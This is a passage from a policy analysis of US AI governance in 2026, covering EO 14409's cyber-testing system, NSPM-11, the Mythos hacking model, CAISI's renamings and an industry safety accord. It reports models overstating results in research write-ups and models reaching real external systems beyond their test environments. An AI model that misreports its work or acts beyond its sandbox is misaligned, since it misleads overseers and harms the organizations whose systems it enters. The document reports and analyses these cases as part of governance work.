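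These officials agreed that the US should beat China but disagreed about how quickly AI would bring change. Wright expected AI to change the world within several years, while Vance expected its economic effects to come fairly slowly. Sacks thought a single company was unlikely to get far ahead of the others, and Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon. The White House probably had no settled forecast behind its policy, though officials may have discussed one in private.

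### The intelligence agencies and Congress

In their 2024 annual threat assessment, under Biden, US intelligence agencies warned that AI and biotechnology were developing and spreading faster than companies and governments could act to prevent dangerous outcomes. In the March 2025 assessment, under Trump, they judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030.

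The date matches a target that China's government set in 2017, so it isn't necessarily a forecast of AI progress. The assessments are also a poor source on officials' beliefs about takeoff, because they cover threats from abroad, and an intelligence explosion could begin in an American company.

Congress addressed AGI more directly in the defense authorization act for 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025. The act ordered the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 1, 2026. The committee would study how AI might develop, including technologies that could lead to AGI, and assess what rival countries were doing. It would also draft a policy for adopting and governing systems more advanced than any in existence, and report to Congress by January 31, 2027.

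This comes close to the contingency planning that Sarma and colleagues recommend. It shows that enough legislators considered AGI possible to ask the military to prepare for it, at about the time Trump's advisers were playing the idea down. It is weaker evidence of Trump's own views, since a president who signs a very long defense bill does not necessarily agree with every provision. A committee also takes few resources, so members of Congress could support one while thinking AGI fairly unlikely.

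### Sacks's claim after another year

By autumn 2026, there was much better evidence on whether AI could do AI research. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, had completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices.

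Anthropic's figures on automated research measure something different, but they also rose steeply between March and August, so two rival companies were automating more of their research over the same months. Sacks overlooked this possibility when he treated competition between companies as a sign that self-improvement was not happening.

OpenAI's numbers do not show that a fast takeoff had begun. Its researchers chose which tasks to hand over, so some of the increase could reflect better choices of task. Work that takes a person an afternoon is also very different from a months-long project that may turn out to rest on a bad idea.

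Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested something closer to original research in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. Despite spending thousands of dollars on experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they knew of the human method.

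The models in Epoch's test also overstated their results in their write-ups. This supports Sacks's remark, made more than a year earlier, that people have to check AI's output. A company that let such systems direct its research might waste a lot of computing power on methods that did not work.

Yet AI agents that fail to match one human invention could still bring rapid progress by other means. A company could gain a great deal from agents that run experiments, fix bugs and make many small improvements to existing methods. Neither OpenAI nor Epoch measured r, the returns to research effort, which describes whether each improvement makes the next one come sooner. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had met its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

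## January to June 2026: government testing returns and the 2024 memorandum is rescinded

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not plan to release to the public because the model was too good at breaking into software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model had found nearly all of the flaws without human guidance.

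Eight weeks later, Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government test such models before release.

### What Mythos could do

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, compared Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, Opus 4.6. They gave each model flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had already fixed, and asked it to turn them into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training also got working attacks by asking Mythos Preview in the evening and checking the result the next morning.

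Anthropic gains from a reputation for building powerful models, but Britain's AI Security Institute had also tested Claude Mythos Preview. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, describes the model as "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving quickly.

Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to hack. Carlini and colleagues wrote that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. AI research draws on the same three abilities, so an official startled by the hacking results had reason to ask about automated AI research too.

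About 50 organizations received access at first, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix flaws in important software before other developers' models caught up, which it expected soon.

### Managing one model at a time

The announcement came while the government was in a legal fight with Anthropic. During contract talks in February, the company had insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic sued after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that only the Pentagon could set such rules and declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Klare says essentially barred it from federal contracts.

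The White House nevertheless wanted access to Mythos. On April 17, officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and called the meeting "productive and constructive", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). By early May, they were writing guidance that would let agencies get around the Pentagon's designation and use new Anthropic models.

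The White House also stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos, according to press reports cited in Kahn's *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026). Kahn calls this an ad hoc licensing process for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was almost as capable, but officials examined OpenAI's plans for wider access less closely. The limit on Mythos later eased. On June 2, after several weeks of work with the government and others, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organizations (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

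Meanwhile, officials discussed more formal arrangements. The White House's national cyber director was working on a plan for the Pentagon to lead safety tests of AI used by federal, state and local governments. A source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) said this work had begun before Mythos. Mythos may therefore have sped up a change already under way in part of the White House. Axios also noted that many of the ideas under discussion had been in Biden's EO 14110.

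On May 5, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that provided for testing models before release (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). It now had agreements with five developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, said in a statement that the new partnerships would help it expand its work "at a critical moment" (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*).

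The Commerce Department wanted CAISI to keep leading the tests, but the intelligence agencies wanted to lead them too, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was running much of the response to Mythos. Trump's advisers also disagreed about how far to go. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested a licensing system like the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

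### The order Trump dropped in May

Trump planned to sign an executive order on AI and cybersecurity on May 21. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to the ceremony, then called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already in the air.

A leaked draft would have let developers voluntarily give the government access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. The draft stated that this did not create a licensing system.

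David Sacks, who had stepped down as Trump's AI adviser in late March, reportedly told officials that week that he would not oppose the testing plan, but then phoned Trump on the day of the ceremony. By Kahn's account of the press reports, Sacks argued that voluntary vetting would work like licensing in practice and delay new models, and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and xAI's Elon Musk also spoke to Trump in the hours before the cancellation. PYMNTS reported that Musk denied pressing Trump to shelve the order.

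Trump told reporters he did not want "to do anything that's going to get in the way" of America's lead over China. A source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

These objections were about the burden of oversight. Nobody is reported to have told Trump that Mythos was less dangerous than Anthropic claimed, or that progress was about to slow down. A company that took part would indeed release its models later than one that did not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that favors light regulation, pointed out that developers had recently released six models in three months. With a 90-day window, the government might have had all six under review at once.

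The law professors Frazier and Rozenshtein thought the order was worth having despite this drawback. They argued that if it were dropped, officials would still intervene in AI, but through private demands and with no settled rules. They said a serious attack might then push officials into hasty and much harsher regulation. The White House's handling of Mythos supports the first part of this argument, because officials were already influencing who could use the model and had published no procedure for doing so.

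Trump was also under pressure to regulate AI more strictly. Days before the planned ceremony, his former adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had urged him to require tests and government approval for powerful models. A poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter rules, found that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release.

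### How EO 14409 works

Trump signed a revised order on June 2, this time in private. In *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, Pompilio (2026) found the text nearly identical to the leaked draft. The lobbying firm BGR identified two notable changes. Trump cut the period of government access from 90 days to 30, although some companies had wanted 14, and he added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies had to consult. Sean Cooksey, a BGR lobbyist and former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over the delay but "lost the war".

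Much of the order is about defending computer systems. Trump gave several agencies 30 days to prioritize defending government networks. He also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies could coordinate the search for software flaws and distribute fixes. Civilian officials had to help institutions such as rural hospitals and community banks get better defensive tools.

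The testing system is in section 3, and the agencies had 60 days, until August 1, to design it. The White House text sets out these steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model".
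3. A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model it is developing is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the defenses of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days come before a model's release to the trusted partners, as the online law and policy journal Just Security pointed out. Many press reports mistakenly described the period as a review before public release. The partners might have privileged access indefinitely, so if developers cooperated, officials could influence who used a model for much longer than a month. The procedure closely resembles what had already happened with Mythos.

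Trump also wrote that nothing in section 3 authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. A developer can decline to take part, or take part and then release a model that worries the NSA. The law firm Jones Walker argued that the arrangement therefore resembles oversight but lacks "the ability to say no". It also thought the cut from 90 days to 30 showed that officials saw the window as a burden on competitiveness, not as a safeguard. The second inference goes too far, because officials could have believed in the tests and still wanted to shorten them. Much of a hacking benchmark can run automatically, so most of the useful results might arrive in the first month.

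Under NSM-25, the institute that became CAISI had been the government's main contact for developers. In the new order, Trump told the lead agencies only to consult the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, and did not mention CAISI. The change had a practical justification because, as Kahn notes, CAISI's experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the NSA's skill in hacking. Biden had also given the NSA the classified cyber tests in 2024, but the NSA now decides which models the whole system covers.

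The new system also covers far fewer dangers. Biden's list included biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, malicious autonomy and the automated development of dangerous models. Under EO 14409, a model qualifies only if it is good at hacking. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as part of a shift from AI safety to AI security. CAISI could still test for other dangers under its own agreements with developers.

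An AI system that was excellent at AI research but poor at hacking would fall outside the order. Such a system may be unlikely, because Anthropic found that hacking ability rose along with coding and reasoning. The cyber threshold might therefore happen to cover most of the models that matter for takeoff, but testers would be measuring their hacking ability rather than their ability to do AI research.

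The Congressional Research Service also warned that major developers might decline to take part and that 30 days might be too short to find some dangers. It noted that the order came with no new money and that the Treasury had not specifically asked Congress to fund the clearinghouse in the 2027 budget. Collecting details of the most capable models and unfixed software flaws in federal systems would, it said, give hackers an attractive target.

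### A compulsory license ten days later

On June 12, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a license for the export, re-export or domestic transfer of two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), Anthropic had to suspend access for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". The company cut off every customer to be sure of complying. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was trying to restore access.

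An official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened the defenses of its national security agencies, perhaps within a few weeks.

Trump's promise about licensing did not prevent this, because he had said only that section 3 of his order created no licensing power. He had not given up the government's existing powers under export law. The government did not publish the letter, so outsiders could not easily judge its legal basis. Anthropic said only that the letter cited "national security authorities", according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

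Sacks had feared that voluntary vetting would turn into licensing. He was right that the government might soon resort to compulsion, but it used a different law and did not need the testing system. Frazier and Rozenshtein's warning about improvised controls seems more justified after June 12, since the order came without published rules and affected only one company.

The letter is also better evidence of what officials believed than EO 14409. The government gives up very little by inviting companies to share models. Shutting down a leading American company's best products was a real sacrifice for an administration that wanted to sell American AI to the world, and only 13 months earlier the same department had announced that it was withdrawing Biden's controls on exporting model weights. Officials must have taken the danger of hacking seriously. But they expected it to ease once they had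 strengthened their own defenses, which suggests they did not think the model might set off a self-improvement loop.

### NSPM-11 replaces Biden's memorandum

On June 5, three days after the testing order, Trump signed NSPM-11, which governs how the military, intelligence agencies and other national security agencies buy and use AI. The memorandum has four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies should make the most advanced models widely available to their staff "without delay".
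- **Adaptation:** they should use commercial or open-source products from a range of suppliers where possible, and develop their own where necessary.
- **Assurance:** the systems they use should be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.
- **Accountability:** commanders and agency heads remain responsible for lawful use, and agencies may not use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance.

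Trump gave agencies 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly obtain models from several vendors. He also ordered a plan for high-security computing facilities and a test range for national security uses of AI, and called for a reserve of outside AI experts the government could draw on.

The strictest provisions concern vendors. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system their staff rely on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policies. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

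Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, told the trade publication Breaking Defense that there was "absolutely no question" that these rules came from the dispute with Anthropic (*Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*). Jessica Tillipman, a specialist in government contracts at George Washington University, saw a broader concern about dependence on single suppliers. She noted that the policy would have little effect until officials wrote it into individual contracts. The possibility of exceptions to the rules matters because the NSA was reportedly using Mythos at the time.

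Trump defined "controllability" as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and correct it when necessary, and he told agencies to prioritize research on it. Researchers who worry about losing control of AI could accept this definition, because it applies whether a system goes wrong through a software error, an enemy attack or a goal of its own. But the rest of the memorandum suggests that he was mainly concerned with other people interfering with the government's systems. A model that could hide its behavior from its operators would fail the monitoring part of the definition, but he did not ask anyone to test whether models could do this.

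Trump ended Biden's policy with NSPM-11, which "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". The White House said in a fact sheet that NSM-25 was outdated, had burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates" and had encouraged dependence on single vendors. The complaint about vendors is odd, since Biden had told agencies to make it easier for new companies to win contracts. The agencies had still come to rely on Anthropic, whose Claude was the first commercial language model the government authorized for classified networks.

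Neither the fact sheet nor the memorandum gives a reason for ending NSM-25's instructions on testing frontier models. Trump did not transfer those duties to another civilian office. He addressed NSPM-11 to 15 officials, none of them from the Commerce Department, and did not mention NIST or CAISI in it. CAISI lost the presidential mandate that Biden had given it, but it still had Lutnick's instructions, the AI Action Plan and its agreements with companies.

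### CAISI loses two directors and its public voice

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI, but dropped him after four days. The department told The Daily Signal that it had decided to move in a different direction while he was still completing the hiring process (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). In an August letter to Lutnick, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on a House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party, wrote that many people blamed the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. The timing makes that plausible, but the department did not confirm it.

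His replacement, Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Taps Chris Fall to Lead CAISI*. Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment had always been temporary. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, who had taken office only on June 30, also became acting head of CAISI.

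CAISI also stopped publishing much of what it learned. On June 9, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told it to pause public reports on its model tests while agencies put EO 14409 into effect. The story, summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, cited unnamed sources and identified National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials responsible. CAISI could continue testing and share its results inside the government. Some officials complained that EO 14409 gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

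Keeping some of this work secret makes sense, because a detailed account of how well a model attacks a particular system could help criminals. There is less reason to withhold results on Chinese propaganda. Khanna said these had disappeared from CAISI's latest evaluations, even though the AI Action Plan had asked CAISI to study the subject. Despite the pause, NIST published a preliminary assessment in July by CAISI and the UK institute of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

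By the summer of 2026, the government had classified its main testing effort and told its civilian testers to say less. Published scores for AI research like those of 2024 would have been far more informative by then.

### A turn to caution, or fewer guardrails?

Klare, writing for the Arms Control Association, saw the two June documents as the start of "a more cautious, custodial stance". He cited the new review of powerful models and NSPM-11's testing requirements, and thought Trump's officials were rethinking their earlier enthusiasm for removing barriers. One of the causes he listed was evidence that advanced models had evaded their developers' limits. Trump did not give this as a reason in either document, though other officials may have had it in mind.

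The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about the memorandum. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC objected that Trump had replaced Biden's framework for national security AI, which banned some uses and required precautions, with only general promises. EPIC also pointed out that Trump referred to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the United States have constitutional rights too.

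EPIC was right about what the text contained when Trump signed it. But Trump had also given officials 90 days to write a new policy for AI in national security systems, and told them to keep it as close as appropriate to OMB's April 2025 rules for civilian agencies. The new policy might therefore restore many of Biden's precautions, though not necessarily his bans.

The Council on Foreign Relations published a more mixed assessment, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (Nguyen and Horowitz). Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, described NSPM-11 as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on technology it could not build itself. He approved of treating speed and safeguards as joint requirements. He thought Trump had settled who controls an AI system once the government is using it, but not who decides what the government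 may lawfully do with it, which had been the other half of the dispute with Anthropic. He wanted Congress to set those limits.

Nguyen also contrasted Biden's reliance on NIST with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. The difference is smaller than this suggests, because the classified tests under NSM-25 were already in-house.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who helped write Biden's policies, found "more continuity than change". He thought the emphasis on human responsibility was sound and updating the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons was reasonable. He mainly doubted whether anyone would trust this White House to follow its own rules. Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he did not see a dramatic break. By contrast, Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

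Much of this disagreement comes from looking at different parts of the policy. Trump became more cautious about who outside the government could use the most capable models, but he also wanted fewer limits on the government's own use, particularly limits set by companies. Someone who believed that AI was becoming a powerful weapon could want both without contradiction.

### A new view of takeoff, or only of cyberattack?

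EO 14409 looks more like a response to new evidence than the January 2025 revocations did, because it followed so soon after Mythos. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) concluded that rapid advances had forced even committed deregulators to accept some exceptions, though the White House still saw beating China as an existential priority.

The change in officials' beliefs seems to have been about hacking. They built their test around it, the clearinghouse deals with it, and the unnamed official gave it as the reason for locking down Anthropic's models. Vance had already raised the same worry in May 2025, but after Mythos there was a specific model and a list of unfixed flaws, and Lutnick described the risk as having become demonstrable.

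The earlier formula can show why the order reveals so little about takeoff. Let q be the probability of a disastrous AI-assisted cyberattack, and h the harm that early testing would avert if one were coming. The government then chooses testing when

p × b + q × h > c

As before, p is the probability of a fast takeoff and b is the harm that oversight would avert if it came. A test that covers only hacking would do little about a fast takeoff, so b is small here. Suppose b is 5, h is 40 and c is 10, with p at 0.2 and q at 0.05. Then pb + qh is 1 + 2 = 3, which is less than c, so the government does not test. If a model like Mythos raises q to 0.3, the sum becomes 1 + 12 = 13, and the government tests. If p instead triples to 0.6 while q stays at 0.05, the sum is 3 + 2 = 5, and the government still does not test. In this invented case, officials could adopt testing without thinking about takeoff,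 or become much more worried about takeoff without adopting testing.

Biden had not asked developers about automated research, and neither EO 14409 nor NSPM-11 does so. Neither document provides for tests of models that companies use internally but do not plan to release. Officials who had come to expect a fast takeoff would probably have wanted this information. Trump called for a classified annex to NSPM-11 within 90 days, and it might address such questions. In the public text he wrote that AI would be "among the most transformative technologies" in the history of US national security, but like Biden he asked agencies to review their guidance only once a year.

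A change of personnel is also part of the explanation. Sacks, the administration's most prominent opponent of AI regulation, left office shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, and Bessent took over much of the work. When Sacks reached Trump by phone in May, he delayed the order for 12 days. If he had still been running AI policy in April, the same evidence about Mythos might not have led to a testing order.

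## July to December 2026: the testing framework, the industry accord and a second renaming

EO 14409 gave federal agencies until August 1 to design the new testing system. On August 3, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalized the framework but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

The White House planned to discuss the draft framework with companies the next day. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among those due to see it at a meeting with the Office of the National Cyber Director. The framework is voluntary, so seeing the draft did not commit a company to anything.

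### A framework without a public text

The framework's main terms presumably follow the June order. Under that order, a developer can give the government access to a model that is very good at hacking for up to 30 days before "trusted partners" receive it. SiliconANGLE reported that the framework might also specify which businesses could use a model early. The White House had not explained how companies would submit their models, how officials would test them, or what could happen after a bad result.

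The text was still secret on September 9, when a group of policy advocates wrote to Trump. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they thanked the administration for trying to make AI both innovative and safe, but said the framework "must be public".

The government has a good reason to keep the hacking tests secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who chooses the trusted partners or whether a company can appeal. Officials may have withheld the procedure because they were still negotiating it with companies or did not want to be bound by it.

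In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu identified a different weakness: the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models pass it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. Liu proposed that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE's or MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centers do not depend on money from AI developers. Agencies would keep the final decision. Liu also wanted NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, and accepted that an extra assessor would add delay and expense. Such a check would make the hacking tests more reliable but would not extend them to other dangers.

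While the agencies designed the framework, officials continued to manage individual releases. SiliconANGLE reports that the White House told OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, much as it had restricted access to Mythos in the spring.

### Models that hacked real targets

In late July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its newest models had broken into three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's prompts had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but because of what Anthropic called a misunderstanding, the model could get online. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorized access, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed tests in which their own models reached beyond the test environment, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

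In the Anthropic cases, the model attacked real systems after people had set up a hacking test badly. Officials had usually discussed two other dangers, criminals misusing a model and a model pursuing a harmful goal of its own. No criminal was misusing the model in these cases, and it did not need a harmful goal because the testers had asked it to hack. Even so, the cases show that a capable model can do damage outside its developer's control before anyone releases it.

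They also expose a gap in the June order. Its 30-day window for government testing opens only when a developer is nearly ready to share a model with partners. A developer may run its own hacking tests well before that, and the government's testing would come too late to prevent an accident during them.

### The accord of September 29

On September 29, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which concerned what companies do inside their own laboratories. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI (which the White House listed as SpaceX in December) and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Meta was not one of the five developers that had CAISI testing agreements in May. Microsoft was, but it did not sign the accord.

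The text takes up one page, with the signatures on another. As Mascellino describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
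2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

Public companies guard against false accounts in much the same way, with financial controls, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee. Financial auditors, however, apply detailed accounting standards, publish an opinion and can face penalties for bad work. AI auditors have no comparable set of agreed standards, though the accord's signatories promised to meet regularly to develop some.

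The accord creates no legal duties, although it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Amodei called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who left his White House post in March but whom Basu still calls a Trump adviser, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

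Basu cites a same-day *New York Times* report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's outside auditor and board committee would give such a warning two more chances to reach someone willing to act. But the company hires the auditor, and its directors also have reason to care about release dates. If the auditor and directors also ignored the warning, the accord would not require anyone to tell the government.

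The accord required no new agency and delayed no model, so Trump administration officials could support it even if they thought the dangers were fairly small. It is therefore weaker evidence of alarm than the June letter that shut down Anthropic's best models.

The first layer goes further than the June order because it applies during training, and so covers models that a company may never release. It also mentions alignment, which Lutnick had left out of his 2025 instructions to CAISI. Monitoring during training could detect the start of a fast takeoff, but only if companies look for automated AI research, which is not among the risks that Mascellino lists.

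### The official meaning of "Super Intelligence"

On the same day, Trump signed an order that replaced the term "artificial intelligence" across the executive branch. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026) applies to agencies' letters, websites, reports and policy documents, but not to statutes.

Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds human abilities. Trump's order uses the term much more broadly, to cover everything that already counted as artificial intelligence under federal law, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The legal definition includes any machine-based system that can "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" in pursuit of goals that people set, which arguably includes an ordinary spam filter.

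Trump's choice of word is therefore no evidence that he expects machines to surpass people. The reasons he gave in the order are slightly more informative. He wrote that today's frontier systems "far exceed" what people imagined when the older term came into use, and that they were rapidly becoming more capable. But he also wrote that they "increasingly amplify human ingenuity", which describes a tool for people rather than a replacement. He gave no date and did not discuss systems that improve themselves.

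The legal definition could still change. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until November 28, to draft a new one. Trump also asked Congress to put the term into law. If the definition set a minimum level of ability, officials would have to decide which systems had reached it, and their decisions would give some evidence of how capable they believe those systems are.

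The September order has made it harder to tell what officials mean by "superintelligence". An official who used the word before the order probably meant very advanced AI, but one who uses it now might mean a chatbot for tax questions. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the term for frontier models that had reached or were approaching the "high bar" of superintelligence. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

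Federal agencies have mostly complied, though not consistently. Giella found both terms on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, its program to strengthen the AI supply chain. Half of the 12 Office of Science projects in an Energy Department announcement about "Super Intelligence" still had "AI" in their names. Trump called people who use the old term "the enemy".

### A task force led by the intelligence director

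On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate AI policy. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would head it. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reports that Clayton is the chair and that the members include Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent. On October 15, *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had adopted its charter.

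An intelligence chief suits a policy focused on hacking and foreign rivals, and Clayton can see classified test results that a civilian adviser might not. He also has experience overseeing companies. In Trump's first term he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises company disclosures and audits.

The task force's remit is broader than security. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

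Trump also asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts, for a report on AI's risks. The White House mentioned the request in a statement for ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published on November 8. The report could matter more to the question of takeoff than the task force, because the advisers could estimate how soon AI might automate its own research, which the administration's orders and plans had not addressed. They could also cover only hacking and weapons, and the statement's description is too brief to rule out either.

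### CAISSI moves closer to the White House

By mid-October the former AI Safety Institute had its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The 2025 renaming had dropped the word "safety", and this one also dropped "AI". The new name follows Trump's terminology order, so it is even weaker evidence of a change in the center's work than the first renaming was.

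The center's resources are a better guide to its importance. It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. When the AP described it in November, it still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research, following the pause reported in June.

Frontier testing is expensive, partly because agents need a lot of computing power. In October the median OpenAI researcher was using $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices. CAISSI's entire budget would cover that level of use for about 17 researchers over a 250-day working year. Developers can give CAISSI free access to their models, which would lower its costs but make it more dependent on the companies it tests.

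Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said Lutnick had invited both men about six months earlier, around the time Anthropic announced Mythos, to help manage the center. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown that the move was needed.

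Two former government officials, however, told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two accounts may describe different stages of the same change.

Critics fear that the arrangement will politicize decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that the White House could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others argue that a small, neglected office needs a powerful backer, and that being closer to Trump could bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

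Both arguments are plausible, but the center was not well protected from politics at the Commerce Department either. Lutnick used its 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek to promote American AI, and the pause in publication came months before the reported transfer. Biden had also wanted the White House to see test results, since NSM-25 required AISI to send them to the national security adviser. The greater danger is White House supervision combined with secrecy. If CAISSI published its scores, outsiders could notice when officials described them misleadingly.

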